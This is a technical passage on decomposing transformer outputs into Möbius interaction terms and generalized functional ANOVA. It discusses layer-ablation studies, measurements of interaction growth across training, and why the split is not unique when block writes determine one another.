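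In the running example, where x = 1, g₁(h) = h and g₂(h) = h², the input and the two writes sum to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. This sum attributes the whole 4 to the second block, although that block would have written only 1 without the first.

In a real model this can leave out a great deal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter language model that was completing factual statements. Direct logit attribution, computed with the recorded divisor, measured the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top choice of token. The total effect was the change in that logit when they ablated the layer, replacing its write with the one from another prompt, and let the later layers recompute. For most layers and prompts the total effect was the smaller of the two, although one would expect it to be larger because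 an ablation can also disrupt later layers. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. The later layers had changed their own writes in ways that partly compensated for the ablation. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the logit after attention layer 18 was ablated, and an additive function of the writes has no term for such a change.

### Switches as inputs

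With the input text fixed, each block i has a switch zᵢ. The block runs normally when zᵢ is 1 and writes zero when zᵢ is 0. The output is then a function of n switches, defined on all 2ⁿ combinations of settings. An experimenter can set any of these combinations, so the natural dependence of each write on the earlier ones does not prevent an exact decomposition.

Let F(S) be the output when only the blocks in the set S are on, in their original order. The running example has four cases:

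| Blocks on | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| First only | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Second only | 1 + 1² | 2 |
| Both | 1 + 1 + 2² | 6 |

Each block alone adds 1 to the output, but the two together add 5. The Möbius term of a set of blocks T isolates this kind of surplus by inclusion and exclusion:

U_T = Σ_{S⊆T} (−1)^{|T|−|S|} F(S).

The term for the empty set is the output with every block off, which is 1. The term for each single block is 2 − 1 = 1, and the term for the pair is 6 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 3. The four terms add up to the true output, 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 6. Game theorists call each term a Harsanyi dividend, the part of a team's earnings that no smaller team within it can account for.

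For any two blocks, the interaction is

U₁₂ = [x + g₁(x) + g₂(x + g₁(x))] − [x + g₁(x)] − [x + g₂(x)] + x,

and after cancellation

U₁₂ = g₂(x + g₁(x)) − g₂(x).

This is how much the first block's write changes the second block's. The faulty sum over paths used g₂(g₁(x)) instead, and the difference between the two is the distributivity error. In the example, the interaction of 3 is the path term, 1, plus the distributivity error, 2. At x = 10, the interaction is 300, made up of the path term, 100, and the 200 by which the sum over paths fell short. The Möbius sum also counts biases correctly, because a constant that the second block always adds appears in U₂ and cancels out of U₁₂.

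The error is now a separate term in the sum, but the nonlinearity remains. Computing the 3 still requires running the second block on x + g₁(x). The Möbius term records the result but gives no formula for it in terms of what the second block does to x and g₁(x) separately.

Blocks can interact without a nonlinearity, because the later block only has to pass on something that the earlier one wrote. If g₂ is linear, the distributivity error is zero and U₁₂ equals the path term g₂(g₁(x)), which is generally not zero. When every block is linear, the Möbius terms are exactly the terms of the sum over paths.

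### Why the terms always add up

The proof takes a few lines. Let N be the set of all n blocks. The sum of all Möbius terms is

Σ_{T⊆N} U_T = Σ_{T⊆N} Σ_{S⊆T} (−1)^{|T|−|S|} F(S).

Collect everything that multiplies one particular F(S). It occurs once for each T that contains S, with a plus sign if T has an even number of extra blocks and a minus sign if it has an odd number. If S leaves out m of the n blocks, there are C(m, j) ways to choose j extra ones, so the coefficient of F(S) is

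Σⱼ (−1)ʲ C(m, j) = (1 − 1)ᵐ.

This equals 0 if m is at least 1. Every run with a block missing therefore cancels, leaving only F(N), the output of the intact network, with a coefficient of 1.

The same argument works for any smaller set R, so the terms for the subsets of R add up to F(R). These 2ⁿ equations, one for each set of blocks, determine all the terms. The equation for the empty set gives the constant, the equations for single blocks then give their terms, and so on for larger sets. Möbius terms are unique because their sum must be exact for every partly ablated network as well as the intact one, whereas functional ANOVA terms are unique because they must average to zero.

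The construction has a close relative in numerical analysis, the anchored decomposition, which Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, set beside functional ANOVA. Both use the same alternating signs. But where functional ANOVA averages over the inputs outside S, the anchored decomposition sets them to a fixed reference value, which for switches is "off". It therefore needs neither a probability distribution nor independent inputs. In terms of the switches, the running example is

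1 + z₁ + z₂ + 3z₁z₂,

and each term vanishes as soon as one of its switches is off. A functional ANOVA of this polynomial would also need probabilities for the switches, and its terms would depend on them.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the intact model and applies the same formula to the changes caused by ablating sets of attention heads. In the running example, switching off either block lowers the output by 4, and switching off both lowers it by 5. The interaction is 5 − 4 − 4 = −3, and the sum is again exact, since 4 + 4 − 3 = 5. The interaction has the same size as before but the opposite sign, and the term for each single block has risen from 1 to 4. Ordinary single-block ablation also gives 4 for each block. Both values include the whole interaction, so adding them counts it twice.

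### Dividing a write among earlier blocks

Möbius terms fit neatly with the exact sum over writes. Take a set T whose last block is ℓ, and pair each run in which ℓ is off with the run that differs only in having ℓ on. The two outputs differ by exactly what ℓ writes, so

U_T = Σ_S (−1)^{|T|−1−|S|} g_ℓ(F(S)),

where S runs over the subsets of T without ℓ. Every interaction is thus a combination of writes by its last block, under different combinations of earlier blocks. If one adds up all the terms that end in ℓ, the result is the write that ℓ makes in the intact network. In the running example, the second block's write of 4 splits into 1, which it would have produced alone, and 3, which depends on the first block.

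Suppose a third block follows and copies the stream, g₃(h) = h. It receives 6 and writes 6. Its write splits into 1 for the block alone, 1 for its interaction with each earlier block, and 3 for all three together. The third-order term is nonzero, even though the third block combines nothing, because it copies the interaction between the first two. If the third block squares its input instead, it writes 36, which splits into 1, 3, 3 and 29 in the same order. A higher-order term can therefore be large because a late block relays an earlier interaction or because it creates a new one, and we can't tell which from the term's size.

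### Interactions grow during training

In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) measured Möbius terms in language models at successive stages of pretraining. They used five Pythia models (410 million to 6.9 billion parameters), OLMo-1B and Amber-7B, all of which have published checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). They switched whole layers on and off, attention and MLP together.

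Computing an exact term for k layers takes a run for each of the 2ᵏ subsets, so Kim and Lim used windows of two to six adjacent layers instead of entire networks. For each window, they computed the highest-order term, starting from the stream that actually entered the window. All the text came from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each term is a vector, because the stream is, so they divided its length by the length of the last layer's write when all the earlier layers in the window are on. In the running example, this normalised term would be 3/4, or 0.75.

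The averages over all windows, at the first and last checkpoints in the study, were:

| Model | Two layers, first | Two layers, last | Six layers, first | Six layers, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 1.38 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 1.23 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 1.40 |
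| OLMo-1B | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 1.08 |
| Amber-7B | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

The normalised term grew in all 35 combinations of model and window size. In the Pythia models, where the first checkpoint has random weights, the initial term was roughly half as large with each additional layer. By the end of training, the six-layer terms were larger than the two-layer terms in every model except Amber-7B. In Pythia-1.4B, the growth began only after about 2.1 billion tokens.

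A value of 1.40 can't be a fraction of the last layer's write. It can exceed 1 because the terms that make up a write are not orthogonal and can partly cancel. For example, the ReLU neuron discussed above receives 3 from one source and −2 from another. If the −2 comes from an earlier block, the neuron outputs 1 with that block on and 3 with it off. The interaction is −2, twice the size of the actual output. For the same reason, the lengths of the terms are a poor guide to how much is lost by dropping some of them.

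The increase at high orders may also be less dramatic than it looks. An interaction is zero if any of its layers writes nothing, so when the writes are small, the interaction is roughly proportional to the product of their sizes. The normalisation corrects for the last layer's write but not for the earlier ones. If training doubled every earlier write relative to the stream, a two-layer term would double, while a six-layer term would grow by a factor of 2⁵ = 32. In Amber-7B, the two-layer term grew by a factor of 1.71, and 1.71⁵ is about 15, close to the observed factor of 14 for six layers. In Pythia-6.9B, the corresponding estimate is 19 but the observed factor is 64, so compounding does not seem to explain all of the growth there. This rough calculation suggests that part of the growth comes from larger writes and not from a change in how the layers combine.

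### Distant layers

Adjacent windows leave out any interaction that skips a layer. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) included these interactions in a study of shortening language models by removing layers. The effect of removing several layers generally isn't the sum of their individual effects because, according to *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026), each removal changes the hidden states that later layers receive. Su and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. They divided the layers into groups of one or two and tested every subset of up to six removed groups (four in Qwen3-14B). They then computed the Möbius terms of the increase in loss, with the intact model as the baseline.

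In each model, removing any one of three to five groups, usually the earliest, more than doubled the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token). Pairwise interactions between the other groups were positive, meaning that removing two nearby groups together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. These interactions faded with distance and were close to zero beyond about ten layers. Kim and Lim's windows therefore cover the pairs that interact most among these less critical layers.

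Interactions also made up a sizeable part of the total. Su and colleagues compared the increase in loss from removing groups together with the sum of the increases from removing each group alone. On average, the discrepancy ranged from 7% of the increase, for two groups in Llama, to 50%, for six groups in Qwen3-1.7B. The discrepancy persisted when they replaced a removed layer with its average write.

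The terms of the loss are not directly comparable with those of the stream, because the loss is a nonlinear function of the output. For instance, pairs of critical groups had large negative interactions, because once removing one group has broken the model, removing another can't make the loss much worse. Decomposing the loss instead of the stream therefore creates additional interactions, even if the layers contribute independently to the stream.

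These negative terms also show why dropping higher-order terms is risky. When a model of the loss used only single-group and pairwise terms to select layers, removing those layers was between 189 and 226,000 times worse than removing the best set. Sobol′'s theorem gives the exact error from dropping higher-order terms in functional ANOVA, but it relies on orthogonality, and Möbius terms are not guaranteed to be orthogonal.

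Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, reached a seemingly different conclusion from Kim and Lim. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured the relative change in each later layer's write, mostly on ten school-level maths problems. For adjacent layers, this change is the normalised two-layer term, except that they took the maximum over tokens and prompts instead of an average. For layers further apart, it combines every term that contains the skipped layer and ends in the later one. Layers in the second half had little effect on one another's writes, which means their Möbius interactions with one another were small, but they still mattered for the predictions.

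The two findings are compatible, because a network can develop strong interactions in its first half while its later layers work more or less independently. Kim and Lim's averages cover all depths, and in Pythia-410M the strongest windows ended up in a band of fairly early layers.

### Does exactness explain anything?

The proof that the terms add up doesn't rely on any property of neural networks, so it holds for any assignment of outputs to subsets. Suppose the true output is still 6 and the all-off output is still 1, but a bug changes the output to 100 with only the first block on and to −50 with only the second. The terms are then 1, 99, −51 and −43, which still add up to 6, so checking the sum would not reveal that two of the four outputs are wrong.

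Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, raised this objection about Möbius terms for a network's input variables, worrying that the terms might be "just a mathematical transformation" that guarantees the sum. They proposed four further tests: whether a few terms account for most of the output, whether the same terms recur across inputs, whether they recur across networks trained on the same task, and whether each term consistently favours one class. Networks trained on tables, images and 3D shapes mostly passed, typically with 20 to 80 sizeable terms per input. Li and Zhang also described extreme cases in which networks failed to learn such terms.

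Layers may not pass the same tests. In Kim and Lim's results, the highest-order terms do not become small, so the sum may not reduce to a short list of terms. Kim and Lim also point out that these terms exist even in networks with random weights, so their presence alone is not a discovery.

Their answer to the objection was a deletion test. They computed a window's term, subtracted it from the stream immediately after the window's last layer, and ran the remaining layers as usual. As a control, they subtracted a random Gaussian vector of the same length at the same place. The table shows the factor by which perplexity rose after each deletion, with the Möbius term before the slash and the random vector after it:

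| Layers in window | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B | OLMo-1B | Amber-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.8 / 3.5 | 14.5 / 2.1 | 10.8 / 2.3 | 6.7 / 3.5 | 6.6 / 3.0 | 218 / 18.6 | 2.3 / 1.20 |
| 3 | 8.2 / 2.8 | 5.7 / 3.3 | 52.5 / 3.1 | 21.6 / 1.24 | 809 / 2.0 | 2.5 / 1.9 | 1.8 / 1.05 |
| 4 | 4.7 / 2.2 | 2.9 / 1.9 | 12.5 / 4.3 | 15.0 / 3.2 | 63.0 / 5.4 | 4.0 / 2.1 | 1.1 / 1.04 |
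| 5 | 6.4 / 5.9 | 7.2 / 3.2 | 35.1 / 2.5 | 167 / 3.9 | 1472 / 162 | 3.9 / 3.6 | 2.7 / 1.09 |
| 6 | 19.8 / 9.4 | 52.9 / 11.9 | 224 / 19.8 | 111 / 5.3 | 1253 / 898 | 19.8 / 7.8 | 1.8 / 1.20 |

Deleting the Möbius term did more damage than the random vector in all 35 cells. For three layers in Pythia-6.9B, deleting the term raised perplexity from 19.3 to about 15,600, while the random vector doubled it. The margin was narrow in Amber-7B, where deleting four-layer terms raised perplexity by about 10% and random vectors raised it by 4%. Some other cells were also close, such as the five-layer windows in Pythia-410M and OLMo-1B.

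This is evidence that the models rely on what the terms contain, which the identity alone cannot show, but it is less specific than it seems. For two layers, deleting the interaction leaves x + g₁(x) + g₂(x), so the later layer writes what it would have written without the earlier one. That is an ordinary edge ablation, and in the running example it gives 3, as before. The test therefore confirms that later layers depend on what earlier layers write, but not that Möbius terms are the right units for describing how they use it. The uninformative decomposition that puts the whole function into a single term would also pass a deletion test, since removing that term removes everything. Arora and colleagues had more specific evidence for their month terms, because they could change a term and predict which direction the model's answer would move.

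The random control is also a weak comparison. A Gaussian vector is equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Earlier work had found that the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders, which approximate activations by combinations of a few learned directions, disturbed GPT-2's predictions far more than random vectors of the same length. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) instead used random vectors with the same pattern of variation as real activations, and most of the gap disappeared, though the result varied by layer. A vector of this kind would be a fairer comparison for a Möbius term. So would an equally long piece of the same layer's write that doesn't depend on the other layers in the window.

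An interaction term can have a large effect, even in a fair comparison, without reflecting an elaborate joint computation. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that LLaMA2-7B has a few enormous activations that appear abruptly in an early layer and stay almost the same for any input. Setting four of them to zero made the perplexity infinite, but setting them to their average values left it unchanged at 5.47. If layers in a window produce such an activation only when they act together, it belongs to their interaction term, and deleting that term destroys the model by removing what is in effect a constant. Kim and Lim did not test whether this explains their largest factors.

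The terms also depend on states that the network never enters in normal operation. For a six-layer window, 57 of the 64 runs skip a layer and then run a later one, which receives a stream unlike any it received in training. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the usual ablations, including zero ablation, are uncalibrated doses on a common scale, and that some lie outside the range of natural activations. Part of a Möbius term may therefore reflect a layer's response to unfamiliar input. The length of the vector also does not show whether the layers complement or duplicate each other. According to Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, even a signed score can conflate the two.

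Using the terms to predict something else gives somewhat better evidence. Kim and Lim removed blocks of two, three or four adjacent layers and tested whether a block's normalised Möbius term predicted the perplexity after its removal. They compared it with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of how similar two layers' representations are, because similar layers may be redundant. The Möbius term had a positive rank correlation with the damage in all 21 cases, ranging from 0.05 to 0.94. CKA was the better predictor for pairs of layers in five of the seven models. The Möbius term was better for blocks of four in six of the seven, which would be expected if it captures dependencies that comparing pairs misses. Depth may explain some of this success, because early layers often interact strongly and removing them also does a lot of damage.

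## Is the split unique when block outputs depend on one another?

An experimenter can set switches independently, but the block outputs that a model computes on ordinary text depend on one another. Generalized functional ANOVA extends the decomposition to dependent inputs, and it still gives a unique set of terms when the inputs are moderately correlated. But in a transformer, one block's output can completely determine another's, and then many different splits satisfy the definition.

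### A weaker form of orthogonality

When the inputs are independent, the main effect of X₁ is the average of f given X₁, minus the constant. If they are dependent, this average also reflects how the distribution of X₂ changes with X₁. For example, if f = x₂ and the two inputs are correlated, the average of f given X₁ changes with X₁, even though f doesn't use x₁.

Generalized functional ANOVA drops this formula and instead imposes a condition called hierarchical orthogonality. Each term must be orthogonal to every function of a proper subset of its own inputs:

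E[f_S(X_S) g(X_T)] = 0 for every proper subset T of S and every square-integrable g.

The interaction of X₁ and X₂ must therefore average to zero at every value of X₁ and at every value of X₂. But the two main effects may be correlated, since neither input set contains the other. The principle goes back to Stone's work on splines, and Ferrere and colleagues credit Huang with stating it explicitly in 1998. Hooker restated it as a constrained optimisation problem in 2007 and gave the decomposition its present name.

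When f has two inputs, the constant plus the main effects is the sum of one-input functions that best approximates f in mean squared error. The interaction is f minus this approximation.

### The square of a sum with correlated inputs

Let f = (x₁ + x₂)² again, but with correlation ρ between the two standard normal inputs. The constant term is the mean of f, which is 2 + 2ρ. By symmetry, we can try main effects a(x₁² − 1) and a(x₂² − 1) with the same unknown coefficient a.

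Given x₁, the average of f minus its mean is (1 + ρ)²(x₁² − 1), and the average of x₂² − 1 is ρ²(x₁² − 1). For the interaction to average to zero given x₁, the main effects must account for the whole of the first expression:

(1 + ρ)² = a + aρ².

Hence a = (1 + ρ)²/(1 + ρ²), or equivalently 1 + 2ρ/(1 + ρ²). The interaction is the remainder,

2(x₁x₂ − ρ) − (2ρ/(1 + ρ²))(x₁² + x₂² − 2).

The interaction's variance is 4(1 − ρ²)²/(1 + ρ²) and the variance of f is 8(1 + ρ)², so the interaction's share of the variance is (1 − ρ)²/(2(1 + ρ²)).

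| ρ | Coefficient a | Variance of each main effect | Covariance of the main effects | Variance of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.20 | 4% | 1% | 90% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 36% | 9% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 1.99 | 27.5% | 22.3% | 0.3% |

The function is the same in every row, but the interaction accounts for anywhere from almost all of it to almost none. The identity 2x₁x₂ = x₁² + x₂² − (x₁ − x₂)² explains why. When the inputs move together, (x₁ − x₂)² is small, so the product is nearly a sum of two one-input functions. The terms also change at individual points. At x₁ = 3, x₂ = −1, the interaction is −6 for independent inputs and −13.4 for ρ = 0.5. In the latter case, the constant is 3 and the main effects are 14.4 and 0.

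At ρ = 1 the inputs are identical and f = 4x₁². The interaction is zero, and the main effects can be c(x₁² − 1) and (4 − c)(x₂² − 1) for any number c. The formula for a approaches the even split, c = 2, as ρ approaches 1, but every other value of c also satisfies the orthogonality condition.

### Variance shares that include covariances

In the row for ρ = 0.5, the variances of the three terms add up to 82% of the total variance. The remaining 18% is twice the covariance of the main effects, which is nonzero because the block outputs depend on one another. The terms themselves still add up exactly to the original function.

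*Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, 2011) defines indices that credit each term with its own variance plus its covariances with other terms. The indices sum to one, and for ρ = 0.5 they are 45%, 45% and 10%. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) reports the variance and covariance parts separately, as structural and correlative contributions. The correlative part can be negative. If f = x₁ + x₂ and ρ = −0.5, each main effect has the same variance as f, so its structural share is 100%, and its correlative share is −50%.

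An analyst can therefore no longer calculate the error from dropping several terms using only their individual variances. For (x₁ + x₂)² with ρ = 0.5, dropping both main effects causes an error equal to 90% of the total variance, although their individual variances add up to only 72%.

Chastaing and colleagues tested their indices on Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₁X₂, with correlated inputs drawn from a mixture of two normal distributions. In 50 simulations of 1,000 observations each, the classical first-order indices averaged 0.64 and 0.65, so their sum exceeds one even without the interaction. The new indices averaged 0.42 and 0.41 for the main effects and 0.17 for the interaction.

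The analytical values they give for comparison are 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22, and they attribute the gap in the interaction to estimation error. But the reference value for the interaction seems to be wrong. It is based on using X₁X₂ minus its mean as the interaction, which violates hierarchical orthogonality. When X₁ = 0, the product is zero for every X₂, so the supposed interaction averages −0.32 there instead of 0. Subtracting the best multiple of X₁² + X₂² already lowers its share to 0.17, in line with the simulations. When inputs are correlated, a term that looks like a pure interaction can contain main effects.

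### Conditions for a unique split

Chastaing and colleagues prove that the terms exist and are unique if the joint density of the inputs never falls too far below what independence would give. For every division of the inputs into two groups S and R, and for some constant M greater than zero, the condition is

p(x) ≥ M · p_S(x_S) · p_R(x_R),

where p is the joint density and p_S and p_R are the densities of the two groups. Any combination of values that would be possible under independence must therefore remain possible, and it can't become more than 1/M times rarer. A density that stays between two positive constants satisfies this.

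Correlated normal variables do not satisfy this condition, because the ratio of the joint density to the product of the separate densities approaches zero as x₁ grows with x₂ fixed at 0. Proving that the terms in the worked example are unique therefore requires a weaker condition, which Il Idrissi and colleagues give in two parts.

Their first assumption rules out perfect functional dependence by requiring that any information two groups of inputs share come from the inputs that belong to both. According to their Proposition 1, this means no group can be a function of another unless one contains the other.

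The second assumption limits how strong the statistical dependence can be. For each pair of groups, it considers the largest correlation between a function of the first and a function of the second, after removing what the groups have in common. The negatives of these correlations fill a matrix with a row and a column for each of the 2ᵈ groups and ones on the diagonal. This matrix must be positive definite, which roughly means that the correlations can't be too strong together. With two inputs, it is enough for the largest correlation to be below one. For jointly normal inputs, the largest correlation is |ρ|, so the worked example has a unique split whenever |ρ| is less than one.

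Each term is an oblique projection of f. Given two different lines through a point on a sheet of paper, any arrow from that point splits in only one way into an arrow along each line. If the lines are perpendicular, dropping a perpendicular from the arrow's tip onto each line gives the two parts, and conditional averages do the same for independent inputs. If the lines meet at another angle, the projection onto each line has to run parallel to the other. As the angle shrinks, a small change in the arrow can cause a large change in its two parts, and when the lines coincide, the split is arbitrary.

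Il Idrissi and colleagues show that the alternating-sign formula for the terms still holds if oblique projections replace the conditional averages. With conditional averages, the formula is correct for every function only if the inputs are independent. For (x₁ + x₂)² with ρ = 0.5, it gives main effects of 2.25(x₁² − 1) and 2.25(x₂² − 1), but the correct coefficient is 1.8. They also point out that hierarchical orthogonality is a choice, and that other constraints could produce other unique decompositions.

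In 2026 Ferrere and colleagues made the terms explicit for continuous inputs that fill a box, with a joint density bounded above and away from zero. Their building blocks use Legendre polynomials, a standard family on the interval from −1 to 1 in which every member except the constant integrates to zero. For a group S, one multiplies a nonconstant polynomial in each input and divides the product by the group's density:

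∏ φ(xⱼ) / p_S(x_S), with j running over S,

up to a constant factor. To check hierarchical orthogonality, multiply this by a function of fewer inputs and average. The average weights each point by p_S, which cancels the denominator. At least one polynomial then stands alone in its variable, and its integral is zero.

These functions form a basis, so every square-integrable f has one set of coefficients, and small changes in f cause only small changes in them. The density has to stay away from zero because of the denominator.

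### A transformer's writes determine one another

These theorems apply to inputs in general, so any conclusion about transformer blocks is an inference from them. Suppose an analyst draws texts at random from a corpus, runs the model on each and uses the recorded writes as the inputs of a functional ANOVA. The model's weights are fixed, so the text determines every write. If the inputs also include the embedding, the first assumption fails, because the embeddings at all positions determine every block's writes.

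Leaving the embedding out doesn't help if the first block's write is different for every text. The first write then identifies the text, which determines the second block's write, so the second write is a function of the first.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives strong reasons to expect this. It proves that different prompts almost surely lead to different residual stream vectors at the last token. For two given prompts, the squared distance between the vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. At least one choice of weights separates the two prompts, so the function is not zero everywhere. Randomly initialised weights therefore fall outside that set with probability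 one, and gradient descent does not move them into it.

They also compared the vectors for 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and counted two vectors as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart. They found no collisions at any layer of any model they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. The proof covers only the residual stream. A similar argument should work for the individual blocks' writes in models with smooth activation functions, because those writes are also analytic functions of the weights, but a ReLU block could write the same vector for two texts.

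The density condition also fails. Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely texts, all with distinct writes. If the blocks were independent, the first block's write from one text would occur with the second block's write from another with probability one in ten billion. That combination never occurs in the data, so no positive M is small enough to satisfy the condition.

Both sets of conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a violation doesn't prove that the split is ambiguous. But the split is ambiguous if each of two blocks' writes identifies the text, because the output is then a function of either write alone. One valid decomposition assigns all of the output except its mean to the main effect of the first block, and another assigns it to the main effect of the second. Any weighted average of the two is also valid.

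The running example shows this with numbers. Let x vary over positive values, with g₁(h) = h and g₂(h) = h² as before. The first block writes w₁ = x and the second writes w₂ = (2x)² = 4x². The output is 2x + 4x², and at least three splits reproduce it:

| Main effect of the first block | Main effect of the second block | Values at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2w₁ + 4w₁² | 0 | 6 and 0 |
| 0 | √w₂ + w₂ | 0 and 6 |
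| 2w₁ | w₂ | 2 and 4 |

Once we move the averages into the constant, every row satisfies hierarchical orthogonality. The last row resembles direct logit attribution, with the embedding x counted as part of w₁, but the definition gives no reason to prefer that row. If x could also be negative, the second row would no longer work, because w₂ is the same for x and −x, but the 4x² part could still go to either block.

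The interaction, however, has to be zero. It must be orthogonal to every function of w₁, and since w₁ determines w₂, the interaction is itself a function of w₁. It must therefore be orthogonal to itself, which is possible only if it is zero. The decomposition thus misses the interaction of 3 found by switching the blocks on and off at x = 1. It describes how the output varies across the pairs of writes that occur in the data, where neither write changes without the other.

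Functional ANOVA allows every square-integrable function as a main effect, however complicated. This includes a function that reads a text off a late write and then reruns the model on it, though calling that a main effect may seem absurd. An analyst could allow only simple functions, which might make the split unique, but the result would then depend on what counts as simple.

### One position, or a few numbers per block

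At a single token position, the embedding holds only the current token, so it doesn't determine an attention write that draws on earlier tokens. But the MLP write is a function of the stream at that same position. In the first layer, the embedding and the attention write together determine it, which the first assumption forbids. An analyst can then rewrite a main effect of the MLP as main effects of the embedding and the attention write, plus an interaction between them. These alternatives describe different circuits, which the analyst is trying to tell apart. The problem also affects attention blocks, because the result of Nikolaou and colleagues is about the last position on its own.

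Another approach is to replace each write with a low-dimensional summary, such as its contribution to one logit or a score for the presence of some feature. If the summaries are coarse enough, many texts share the same value of one summary and differ in another, so the conditions for uniqueness can hold. Without rounding, even a single-number summary may have a different value for every text in a corpus.

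Coarse summaries do not determine the model's output, so the analyst can decompose only the average output given the summaries. The terms add up exactly to that average, but they do not include the difference between it and the model's actual output.

Summaries can also hide an interaction even when the split is unique. Suppose a feature in a later block is present only when a feature in an earlier block is, so that one of the four combinations of present and absent never occurs. The logical AND of the two features then equals the later feature alone, and the decomposition counts it as a main effect of the later block. The missing combination violates the density condition of Chastaing and colleagues, but the terms are still unique. Such cases are likely in circuit analysis, since later features often build on earlier ones.

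The order of the blocks could be used to choose one split. Some methods for correlated inputs keep the first input and replace each later one with the part that the earlier ones don't predict. Chastaing and colleagues note that the result depends on the order of the inputs, but a transformer's blocks have a natural order. However, the method would credit everything to the first block whose write identifies the text, because that write would be enough to predict all the later ones.

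### Adding noise

Adding independent random noise to each write ensures that no write exactly determines another. If the noise also passes through the rest of the network, the output is still a function of the noisy writes and any other random variables. But the decomposition then applies to a noisier network, and its terms depend on the amount of noise.

The interaction's share of f's variance depends strongly on how correlated the inputs are. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be copies of the same normal signal with independent noise added to each, and let f = (x₁ + x₂)². If the noise in each copy has four times the signal's variance, the correlation is 0.2 and the interaction's share is 31%. If the noise and signal have equal variance, the correlation is 0.5 and the share is 10%. If the noise has a hundredth of the signal's variance, the share is about 0.0025%. An analyst could obtain almost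 any share up to 50% by adjusting the noise.

Causal versions of functional ANOVA also rely on noise. *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) starts from a directed graph that shows which variables cause which. Each variable is a function of its causes and its own noise, and the noise terms are independent. Substituting the equations into one another makes the final outcome a function of the noise terms alone, so the classical decomposition applies. A variable's total contribution is the total Sobol index of its noise.

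Different causal graphs can split the variance differently even when the observed data are the same. Gao and Zhao consider two independent variables, W₁ and W₂, which are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an outcome Y = W₁W₂. If neither variable causes the other, all the variance belongs to their interaction. If instead W₂ is W₁ multiplied by an independent random sign, the observed data look the same, but Y equals that random sign, so all the credit goes to W₂. When one variable is an exact copy of another, the method credits the original. In one of their examples, a television presenter who reads out a weather model's forecast gets no credit for its accuracy.

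They also apply the method to a small neural network with two hidden nodes and three inputs that have standard normal noise. Each hidden node squares a weighted sum of the inputs and adds its own noise. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden nodes. In a second version, they reduce the hidden noise to a sixth of its original size, which makes the variance it contributes 36 times smaller. Without any hidden noise, the hidden nodes would contribute nothing by this measure, even though they would still square the weighted sums.

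A transformer with fixed weights is in this last situation. Its causal graph is known exactly, but its blocks have no noise of their own, so all the variance is attributed to the input text and none to the blocks. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) gives the same result for any node that only copies its parent.

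They illustrate their measure with trains. If train A delays train B, and B delays train C, the intrinsic contribution of B is only the delay that B adds to what it inherited from A. They distinguish this from the effect of intervening on B, for example by making it run on time, and regard both as valid answers to different questions. Ablations measure the effect of intervening, so a block can matter a great deal under ablation even if it adds no randomness of its own.

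### Estimates for a small set of concepts

Estimating the terms is practical when there are few inputs and none of them determines another. Ferrere and colleagues' estimator fits coefficients for main effects and, in some cases, pairs of inputs. On six tabular datasets with 8 to 81 inputs, the fitted terms explained 85% to 100% of the variance of the trained models' outputs. Those inputs were table columns, such as age or house size, so the results don't show that a transformer's writes would have equally simple structure.

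*Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) introduces TreeHFD, which estimates the decomposition for a model made of many decision trees. TreeHFD needs only a sample of the inputs, whereas the earlier algorithm by Lengerich and colleagues requires their distribution. For each tree, TreeHFD collects the thresholds at which the tree splits each input and uses them to divide the input space into a grid. It then fits terms that are constant within each cell and enforces the orthogonality condition cell by cell instead of at every point. This makes the calculation an ordinary least-squares problem.

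The terms sum exactly to the trees' predictions. Hierarchical orthogonality holds exactly for each tree in this discretised form, but only approximately for the whole ensemble. Bénard bounds the error by how much the input density varies within a cell.

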